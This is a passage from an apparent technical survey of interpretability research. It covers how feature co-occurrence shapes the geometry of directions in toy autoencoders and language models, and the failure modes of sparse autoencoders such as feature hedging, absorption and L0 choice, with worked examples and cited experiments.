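*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela and Joshi, 2026) tested this by keeping the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned and replacing its encoder with FISTA, a faster version of the step-by-step method above. FISTA searched for the best values separately for each activation, but performance on unfamiliar combinations of features still fell short of what sparse coding can achieve. The paper attributes the failure mainly to the learned directions, many of which were substantially wrong. The two findings are compatible, because using a better encoder during training can also improve the directions,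 whereas replacing the encoder afterwards leaves them unchanged.

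## Word co-occurrence data: how feature statistics shape the angles

In trained networks, feature directions are related to the data, although the model h = Wf allows any set of directions with any data and several of the recovery guarantees assume that the two are unrelated. Experiments on small networks show that the angle between two feature directions depends on how often the features occur together. Features that usually occur together may end up orthogonal or closely aligned, depending on how many dimensions the layer has for its features.

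### Correlated pairs in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model, which rebuilds the feature values f as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b holds one constant per feature. They used correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, the features were either all present or all absent on each input, but when present, their values varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was present at a time.

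With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up at a right angle. Four directions had to fit in a plane, so each feature overlapped with a member of the other pair. This arrangement avoids overlap between features that are always present together. With two anticorrelated pairs, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions, like the mutually exclusive features in the one-dimensional layer.

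With three correlated pairs, two dimensions no longer had room to keep every pair orthogonal. The six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other, 60 degrees apart. When features are present together, positive interference makes their readings too high, but negative interference could cancel them completely.

When the features were less sparse, some pairs merged into a single direction. No pair merged while each feature was present on less than about 5 percent of inputs. One pair merged between 5 and 15 percent, and all three merged between 25 and 50 percent. The network represents a merged pair only by its principal component, the sum of the two values divided by √2, and loses the difference between them. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the sum keeps seven eighths of the pair's total mean square, whereas storing only one feature would keep half.

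In a larger model with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between the sets. The ten features in a set always occurred together, so their values were strongly dependent even though their cosines were close to zero. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks arrange features this way, PCA might work on a narrow range of inputs, because the features active on those inputs would hardly overlap. They also warned that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

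### Features taken from real text

The correlations in those experiments were artificial. The sets were unrelated to one another, so a few directions could not summarise all the features. Words in real text have more complicated relationships. "January" often appears near "February", both appear near "snow", and all three are more common in some kinds of article than in others.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same toy autoencoder on word co-occurrences in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words such as "the". Each word is a feature, with a value of 1 if the word appears anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 for validation. The correlations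 between features come from real text, and the researchers know every feature value, which they would not in a language model.

They also trained autoencoders without the ReLU for comparison. These are easier to analyse, and they show how interference can improve a reading.

### Why interference can help

Let g_i be the value of feature i minus its average. The constant b_i accounts for the average, so a linear autoencoder only has to reconstruct g. Let P = WᵀW, so that P_ij = w_i · w_j and the list of readings is Pg. The covariance matrix of the features has the average of g_i g_j in row i and column j. By a classical result, the squared error is smallest when P projects g onto the top d principal components of this matrix.

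Suppose the covariance matrix has rank d or less. Every list g then lies in the space spanned by those components, so projecting it changes nothing and Pg = g. Row i of this equation is

g_i = P_ii g_i + Σ_{j≠i} P_ij g_j,

where the sum is the interference. It equals (1 − P_ii) g_i. Since P is a projection, P_ii is between 0 and 1. The interference therefore has the same sign as the signal and is exactly the amount needed to complete it.

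The smallest example has two features that always have the same value, stored in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 0.707. If both have value 1, h is 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, and each reading is 0.707 × 1.414 = 1. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature. Both readings are exact, even though the cosine similarity between the features' weights is 1, the highest possible.

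In the layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the diagonal entries of P add up to 1,000, so P_ii averages 0.1. The optimised probes in the earlier example also reduced the reading of a present feature to about 0.1, and because the values were uncorrelated, the other features did not compensate for the reduction. If the covariance has rank 1,000 or less, the other features contribute the remaining 0.9 on average. The lower bound of σ²(n − d) on linear error assumes uncorrelated values, so it does not apply here.

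This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared entries of W add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is d. If a network instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature's own signal must be close to full strength, so each direction must have a length near 1 and the squared entries add up to about n. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 for the first solution and about 10,000 for the second. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared weights, therefore favours the first.

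The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank. The linear autoencoder's average squared error is the variance outside the top d components, and part of that error appears as false readings for absent words. A ReLU with a negative constant can remove many of these false readings, so one network can use both methods. Prieto and colleagues use the term linear superposition when a linear decoder can read overlapping features accurately, and non-linear superposition when only a non-linear decoder can.

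### Twelve features on a circle

To see when a network uses each method, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve features arranged in a circle, like the months of a year. For each sample, they chose a point on the circle and made features near it likely to be present and features on the far side unlikely. Neighbouring features therefore often occurred together, and opposite ones rarely did.

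With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features much as the linear one did, following the circle in the data. In two dimensions, the ideal linear solution spaces the twelve directions 30 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1/6. Each feature that is present then adds 1/6 to its own reading and 0.14 to each neighbour's, and subtracts 1/6 from the opposite feature's. If all twelve features are present, the contributions to each reading cancel.

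With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in opposite pairs instead of in a circle. Six pairs need at least six dimensions for each pair to have its own axis. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction and no trace of the circle remained.

The data were the same at every width, so neighbouring features co-occurred just as often when their cosine was 0.87 as when it was zero. The angles therefore depend on both the data and the width.

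### Clusters, months and the Beatles

In the word experiment with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions. Verbs, proper names and sports terms formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the directions. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights.

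In the WikiText samples, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". PCA places the months in a circle, both when applied to their twelve columns of data and when applied to the twelve directions that a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder learned for them. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards those of the months they occur with. As a result, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

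The reading for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 when it was the only word in the input. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were more extreme, each with an R² of almost zero on its own but above 0.5 on real text. In 81 percent of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reading. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant usually kept the reading at zero.

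A high R² for "Beatles" therefore doesn't mean that the layer stores the word separately from its context. The decoder partly relies on the surrounding words, so it will do badly when the word appears in an unusual context. This makes the "Christmas in July" problem for probes more likely, since a network trained on correlated features may depend on those features appearing together.

Word frequency also matters. In an 800-dimensional model, with an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably fell below the threshold. As the researchers increased the model's width, the months became nearly orthogonal, but the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement.

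The directions of words that the autoencoder could barely reconstruct (R² below 0.3) still formed meaningful clusters. A meaningful arrangement of directions is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents its features accurately. Under the definition of superposition that requires features to be recoverable, these words are not in superposition.

Correlated features tend to be aligned in narrow layers and become orthogonal when the layer is wide enough. The months, for example, went from aligned to orthogonal as the layer grew. This difference in width explains why the clusters are consistent with the 2022 finding that correlated features become orthogonal.

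### Attacks that transfer between models

If the data determine the angles, separately trained models should learn similar ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

Their classifier receives evidence for n classes, compresses it into d dimensions and must name the class with the most evidence in total. Each class has a direction w_i, which the network uses both to store the evidence and to read it. To move an input from class a to class b, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

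w_i · (w_b − w_a).

The attack also changes the evidence for any unrelated class whose direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. In the main experiments, attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When d equalled n, the class directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The formula contains only inner products, so rotating all the directions together does not affect the attack, but rotating just one does. For example, suppose w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), and the third direction is either (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71). Both sets have a coherence of 0.71. In an attack from class 1 to class 2, the evidence for class 3 stays the same in the first set but falls sharply in the second.

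Stevinson and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points in each of three conditions. In the first, inputs were uncorrelated. In the second, each class had a partner whose inputs were active at the same time. In the third, a random phase made classes close together on a circle likely to be active together. For each of the 45 pairs of models in a condition, they correlated one model's cosine similarities between classes with the other's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the cosines followed the same pattern in both models.

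| Inputs | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 in 10 | 90 in 30 | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Correlated around a circle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

The last column gives the share of attacks designed for one model that also fooled another. With uncorrelated inputs, many arrangements work equally well, so each model learns a different one. Paired correlations made partners orthogonal, as Elhage and colleagues had found in 2022, but did not fix the other angles. Correlations around the whole circle fixed the order of all the classes. Elhage and colleagues had also suggested that correlations might explain why attacks transfer, but had not tested this.

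Stevinson and colleagues interpret the arrangements as avoiding interference between features that often occur together, whereas Prieto and colleagues found networks that exploit this interference. The network in the Stevinson study only has to find the largest total, while the one in the Prieto study has to rebuild every value. Stevinson and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Prieto's, leave open which behavior is usual in deep networks.

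Image classifiers gave partly similar results. The researchers trained vision transformers on ten kinds of object and made them compress each image into between 2 and 10 dimensions before choosing a label. The cosines between classes agreed closely across training runs, with correlations from 0.99 at two dimensions to 0.80 at ten. "Cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, more likely because cats and dogs look alike and the network confuses them than because the labels co-occur, which they cannot do when every image has only one. When the researchers started from a model pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was nearly perfect, the classes were evenly spaced, and their order varied at random between runs.

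### What an angle can and cannot reveal

A large cosine between two feature directions can arise because the features occur in the same contexts and each helps to reconstruct the other, as in the word experiment. Researchers sometimes attribute it instead to crowding, in which a layer without enough room places unrelated features close together. Room still matters, since the months separated in wider layers, but the data determined which features were placed together. Comparing the angles with co-occurrence counts can help to distinguish the two cases. If the pairs with large cosines are no more correlated than other pairs, co-occurrence is a poor explanation.

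Small cosines are not evidence that feature values are independent, as the sets of ten in the 2022 experiment show. Opposite directions are also ambiguous, because both mutually exclusive features and sparse independent features can form opposite pairs.

All these autoencoders used tied readouts, so the angle between two features' directions determined how much they interfered. Real networks can use separate probes, which can ignore a component that all the directions share. A large cosine in a language model could therefore come from a shared component, as in the aligned construction, rather than from crowding or co-occurrence.

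### Circles without correlation

Some geometric structure does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where 112 is followed by 0. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the training and validation data combined, so no two numbers were correlated. The network still arranged them in circles. In a second task, a network predicted the compass direction from one American city to another. A linear probe trained on some of the cities then predicted the map coordinates of the others with an average R² of 0.98.

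Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "January", is present. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network computes with the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting those two values produces a circle, even if the layer has plenty of dimensions and no features are in superposition.

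To check that the networks used these quantities, they removed everything else from the representations. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent on the map task and from 100 to 94 percent on addition. When they removed only the quantities, it fell to 22 percent on the map task and 3 percent on addition. In the word experiment, by contrast, the circle of months matches the co-occurrence data, and the task requires no calculation with dates. Both explanations could be true of the same circle in a language model, because the model may learn the order of the months from co-occurrence and also use it to work out dates.

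### From word counts to language models

Language models predict the next word, whereas the autoencoders rebuild a list of words, so the autoencoder results may not carry over to language models. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the usual language-model architecture, on the same text. The transformer developed clusters and a circle of months too. However, its task was to list which words had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task, so the experiment tests the architecture more than the objective. Prieto and colleagues describe the word setting as intentionally simple and have no complete theory of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

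The evidence about months in actual language models is better. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in simple word-embedding models, which give each word one vector, and reported that the predicted shapes match those in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the analysis of word embeddings to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales, but only suggests that the same rule might describe activations in language models.

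Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. For months, this would be something like the time of year. "January" and "February" can get similar directions because both occur with words such as "snow". Two features with a large cosine may therefore never appear on the same input, so a researcher who explains the cosine by co-occurrence needs to look at the contexts the features share.

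## Orthogonal features that sparse autoencoders mix: recovering unknown directions

A sparse autoencoder can learn overlapping directions for two features that tend to occur together, even when the network's directions for them are orthogonal. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) isolated this effect with artificial features whose directions are exactly orthogonal. Such features are linearly independent and don't interfere with one another, so the errors must come from the feature values and the training of the autoencoder.

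### Five features and too few active latents

The smallest experiment has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40 percent of inputs, so an input contains two features on average. One feature, called the hub, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. For on-off features this common, that means the hub is present on 64 percent of the inputs that contain a given other feature and 24 percent of the inputs that lack it.

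The BatchTopK autoencoder has five latents, enough for one per feature. It processes many inputs at once and keeps only the largest latent activations among them. The researcher sets the average number kept per input, called L0, which does not have to be a whole number.

With L0 set to 2, the true average, the autoencoder learned all five directions exactly, despite the correlations. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the hub's direction, but none of one another's, even though training started from the correct solution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations to −0.4, the hub's component became negative. At zero correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the correlations got stronger and as L0 fell, and with L0 below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

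A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. The autoencoder again learned every direction when L0 was correct, at 11. With L0 at 18, many latents were still right, but with L0 at 5 all of them were wrong. An autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered from starting too low.

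Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then let the five feature directions overlap slightly. They had to raise L0 from 1.8 to 1.9, because 1.8 now damaged the latents too much to analyse. The results were noisier, but the sign of the mixing still followed the sign of the correlation. Overlap therefore makes the task harder but doesn't cause the mixing.

### Why mixing lowers the reconstruction error

Training an autoencoder penalizes the squared error between each activation and its reconstruction. Suppose that one latent is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, and that feature 2, which is orthogonal to feature 1, has no latent of its own. The reconstruction also includes a constant vector. The reconstruction's component along feature 2 is then b when the latent is off and b + c when it is on, where b comes from the constant vector and c is the amount of feature 2's direction mixed into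 the latent.

The squared error is smallest when each of these values equals the average of feature 2 in that situation. For on-off features this gives

b = P(2 | not 1) and c = P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1),

where P(2 | 1) is the share of inputs with feature 1 that also contain feature 2. Compared with the best reconstruction that has c = 0, mixing lowers the error by ρ² times the variance of feature 2, where ρ is the correlation between the features. Mixing therefore pays whenever the correlation is not zero, and c has the same sign as the correlation.

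In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. They kept feature 1 present on 25 percent of inputs and varied how feature 2 depended on it. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to their settings.

| How feature 2 occurs | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | Constant b | Mixing c |
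|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| More often with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Less often with feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained autoencoders matched the signs in the table. When the features were independent, the latent contained only feature 1, and the constant contained feature 2 at a strength of 0.2. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, its component in the latent was about a quarter the size of feature 1's. This ratio is slightly higher than the formula gives, probably because the trained latent also read some of feature 2 from the activation.

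Chanin and colleagues call this behaviour feature hedging. It requires correlation between features and fewer latents than features. With two latents for two features, the autoencoder learned both features correctly, whether they were correlated or anticorrelated. *Sparse but Wrong* describes the same incentive when every feature has a latent but too few latents may be active at once.

A stronger L1 penalty on latent activity prevents some hedging. If feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, a latent that contains a little of it also activates on those inputs, which increases the penalty. A high enough penalty removed the mixing between positively correlated features, except when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, because mixing then did not make the latent active more often. It also did not help with negative correlations, where the negative component makes the latent less active.

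Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof for their own experiment is broader, but it omits the constant. In their worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both features occur on another 40 percent, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Only one of the two latents may be active on any input. If each latent points along one feature, the average squared error is 0.4, because the reconstruction misses feature 2 whenever both features are present. If the first latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in a 60:40 ratio, the error falls to 0.154.

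Without a constant, mixing would reduce the error even for independent features. If each of two independent features is present on 40 percent of inputs, the same kind of calculation gives an error of 0.16 for separate latents and 0.08 for a mixture of two parts to one. Yet the five-feature experiment showed no mixing at zero correlation, probably because the trained autoencoders have a constant, which can supply the average of whatever the active latents leave out. Mixing then helps only with the part that other features help to predict. This also explains the negative components, which the proof does not predict because, without a constant, the best mixture of two features that are ever present together is always positive.

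### Hedging and sparsity in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the evidence that real autoencoders mix them is indirect. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and trained it further, alongside a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the extra training should remove that part and shift the old latent's direction along the new one's. They measured these shifts and subtracted what random directions would produce. They tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2b. The shifts were much larger in narrow autoencoders, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but never fell to zero.

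However, a mixed latent can be correct. The 2022 toy models sometimes merged two correlated features into one direction, and Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that reproduces such a direction describes the model correctly, even though it does not match the list of features that generated the data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to choose L0 when the true number of active features is unknown. If latents share components of the same features, their directions overlap, so the average absolute cosine between latents should be smallest when L0 is right. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was smallest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was still roughly at 11 when the 50 features were placed in a 40-dimensional space, where some of them had to overlap.

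They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many values of L0. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The autoencoders near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a known property. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, but they estimate that layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b needs an L0 of 200 to 250.

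The measure works best if the model's own features are nearly orthogonal. If related features have aligned directions, as in the word co-occurrence experiments, the smallest average cosine may not occur at the correct L0. But the model stays the same while L0 changes, so a sharp rise at low L0 must come from the autoencoder. The measure is therefore better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, and in one layer of Gemma-2-2b it was almost constant over a wide range of L0. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

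Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower error, which can hide the problem. In the 50-feature experiment at an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88, so researchers relying on this comparison would have rejected the correct directions.

Correcting L0 does not stop latents from mixing features when there are too few latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents still mixed in some of the other 25 features.

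### What unknown directions require

If two feature directions are known and linearly independent, linear probes can read both values exactly, even when the features always occur together. But linear independence is not enough to recover the directions when they are unknown. If the two values always have the same ratio, as with the two words of a fixed phrase, the activations show only a weighted sum of the two directions, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

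Activations alone don't determine the feature directions, even when the features don't always occur together. For any invertible matrix A, the directions WA⁻¹ with the values Af give the same activation as the directions W with the values f. Someone who knows neither W nor f must therefore assume something about the values, such as sparsity or statistical independence. Even then, the order of the features and the lengths of their directions remain undetermined, because the activation stays the same if the features are reordered along with their values, or if a direction is doubled and its value halved.

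Knowing that features have orthogonal directions and uncorrelated values is not enough to recover those directions. If two orthogonal directions of length 1 carry uncorrelated values with equal variance, the activations vary equally in every direction of their plane. PCA then cannot distinguish the features' directions from any other pair of orthogonal axes in that plane.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more than the variance. One version looks for directions with extreme kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose two independent features are each present on 5 percent of inputs, with value +1 or −1 equally often. The kurtosis is 20 along either feature's direction but only 11.5 halfway between them, because sums of independent variables are closer to a normal distribution.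 ICA can therefore identify the feature directions by their higher kurtosis.

If the values followed bell curves, the kurtosis would be 3 in every direction and the features would be impossible to find. ICA's standard theorem therefore assumes that the values are independent, that at most one of them follows a bell curve, and that the matrix of directions is invertible. The method needs both assumptions about the values, because independence alone does not distinguish one rotation of the bell curves from another.

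Dictionary learning relies on sparsity instead. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), Spielman, Wang and Wright give efficient algorithms for recovering the directions when they are linearly independent and there are as many of them as dimensions. They assume that whether a feature is nonzero on one input is independent of the other features and inputs. In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014), Arora, Ge and Moitra allow more directions than dimensions if the coherence is low. Their features need not be fully independent, but no small group may be nonzero together much more often than if they were independent.

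The algorithm depends on this condition because it searches for groups of activations that share the same active feature, relying on the fact that two activations with a large inner product usually share one. If two features nearly always occurred together, their groups would be nearly identical, and the algorithm could not assign each group to a single feature.

In principle, feature directions can be recovered even when the features are not statistically independent. If five features have directions in a plane and exactly one is present on each input, every activation lies on one of five lines through the origin. Plotting enough activations reveals the directions, though not the lengths of the feature vectors. These features are mutually exclusive, so they are not independent, and their directions are linearly dependent and far from orthogonal.

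*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) extends this idea to several active features. The data must contain enough examples of enough different sets of active features, and the directions must satisfy a spark condition like the one for recovery with known directions.

An example with three features in three dimensions shows why it matters which features occur together. If exactly two features are present on each input and all three pairs occur, the activations fill three planes. Any two of these planes share one feature and meet along its direction, so all three directions can be recovered. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, only two planes remain, and they meet along w₂, so only that direction can be recovered. Because feature 1 then never occurs without feature 2, w₁ could be replaced by w₁ + 0.5w₂, with the value of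 feature 2 lowered to compensate. For example, 2w₁ + 3w₂ equals 2(w₁ + 0.5w₂) + 2w₂, and both versions use two features.

Independence is thus one way to make recovery possible, because independent features eventually occur in every combination as long as each is sometimes present and sometimes absent. Features with a correlation of 0.4 can do so too, which is consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*, where the autoencoder recovered the features correctly when L0 was 2. The counting argument is of little practical use for a whole language model, though, because with 20 of 10,000 features active, no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible sets. A uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique answer.

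### When one feature implies another

A feature that never occurs without another causes a different failure from hedging. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent's latent kept the right direction but became inactive whenever the child was present. The child's latent responded to the right inputs, but its direction became the sum of the parent's and child's directions. The other two latents were still correct.

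The sparsity penalty explains this result. The parent was present alone on 20 percent of inputs and with the child on 5 percent. With separate latents, the average total activation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. If a single latent with value 1 represents the parent and child when they occur together, the total falls to 0.25. If the autoencoder keeps its directions at length 1, the combined latent needs a value of 1.41, and the total is about 0.27. Reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so the penalty alone determines which has the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues show that partial absorption also reduces the penalty, so the penalty falls steadily from separate latents to full absorption.

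Red-triangle latents reduce activity in the same way, but red and triangle also occur separately. In absorption, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so no example in the data could contradict the combined direction. The true directions are orthogonal, but the learned ones have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The learned directions are still linearly independent, so a test for linear dependence would not detect the problem.

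In Gemma-2-2b, one latent appears to detect words that begin with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, but the latent is about five times as active as the S latent would be, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. When they first took the S component out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that someone monitoring only the S latent would have missed.

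They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser autoencoders. They caution that the measure depends on three hand-chosen thresholds, that the tests on language models cover only first letters, and that nobody has estimated how often the measure gives false positives.

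Narrowing an autoencoder worsens hedging, while widening it worsens absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, try to combine several widths. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set.

The parent and child example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent. If that latent switches off when the child is present, the first group misses both features on 5 percent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it stays on, the group misses only the child, and the error is 0.05. This difference can easily outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty from switching the latent off.

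But the first group is a very narrow autoencoder. Mixing 0.2 of the child's direction into the parent's latent lowers the error further, from 0.05 to 0.04, as in the hedging experiment. *Feature Hedging* finds that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the groups different weights in training improved the balance, but both problems remained. Shi and colleagues add that the nested groups impose a hierarchy, so a hierarchical result is not evidence that the model itself uses a hierarchy.

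### Failures that begin with the objective

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders generally fail to recover even statistically independent features. They analyze a simplified autoencoder, without a constant or a sparsity penalty, on feature directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons. An optimal autoencoder has latents along the true directions, but its activations are often wrong. For example, when two features on opposite directions have values 1.0 and 0.8, the latents' activations are 0.2 and 0.

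Linear dependence causes this error, not learning. The two features partly cancel, as in the one-dimensional layer, so no decoder could recover their values even with known directions. Recovery becomes exact in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit, if there are as many latents as features, the correct directions are also the only optimal ones, apart from reordering.

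For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight to errors in dimensions that many features share, and report that this makes latents easier to interpret and more specific to single features. This reweighting changes which errors training penalizes most, but it cannot restore values that are no longer distinguishable in the activation.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces several failures to the training objective. It analyses the objective assuming unlimited data, which rules out a shortage of data or poor optimisation as the cause. Merging features and splitting one feature into several latents can both improve the objective directly. Absorption arises in steps because each latent the autoencoder learns changes what is left to explain. Training runs with different starting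 points can also reach different solutions for this reason.

Shi and colleagues describe a simple example of splitting, taken from Makelov and colleagues (2025). The data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieves a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. A researcher who found many specialised latents in such data could easily mistake them for finer features of the model.

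The event-regimes paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, meaning the inputs on which the feature is present and its strength on them. In general, recovering one doesn't guarantee recovering the other. In absorption, for example, the parent's latent has the right direction but the wrong activation pattern, while the child's latent responds to the right inputs but has the wrong direction. The two kinds of recovery coincide only when the combinations of active features have a suitable structure, such as when one feature dominates each input on which a latent is active.

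*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives a small example without any hierarchy among the features. A toy model represented 22 features well in eight dimensions, and a well-trained autoencoder had a matching direction for each of them. For two of the 22, however, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17. Bal traces this kind of failure to features represented in opposite directions. The usual score takes the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent that points directly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match, even though its activation stays at zero when the feature appears. This is a preprint about a toy model, so the proportions are weak evidence about language models, but the scoring problem could arise wherever researchers ignore the sign of the cosine.

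Positive results hold under narrower conditions. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats sparse autoencoders, transcoders and related methods as one optimisation problem. It gives conditions on the sparsity of the features, the number of latents and the activation function under which the best solutions recover the true features. Shi and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who prove recovery for a modified autoencoder under an assumed model of how activations arise. These results don't contradict the failures above, because their assumptions about the data rule those failures out. To apply them to a language model, a researcher would need evidence other than sensible-sounding labels that the model's features meet the assumptions.

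Another approach is to choose the inputs instead of relying on the combinations of features found in existing text. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu (2026) proves that an algorithm that can choose inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover the directions inside a certain class of functions, even when the directions outnumber the dimensions. For a language model, unusual texts could separate features that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", but not the word "short" from its first letter. To find out whether the model represents those as two features, a researcher has to edit the activations or examine the weights that act on them.

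## Orthogonality under different inner products: what cosine similarity shows

Changing the coordinates used to describe a layer can change whether two directions are orthogonal, but it does not change whether they are linearly dependent or what values the features take. The common claim that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions therefore depends on which coordinates are used.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

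The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their inner product is now 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. An activation that was 2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) becomes 2 × (3, 1) + 5 × (3, −1), with the same feature values of 2 and 5.

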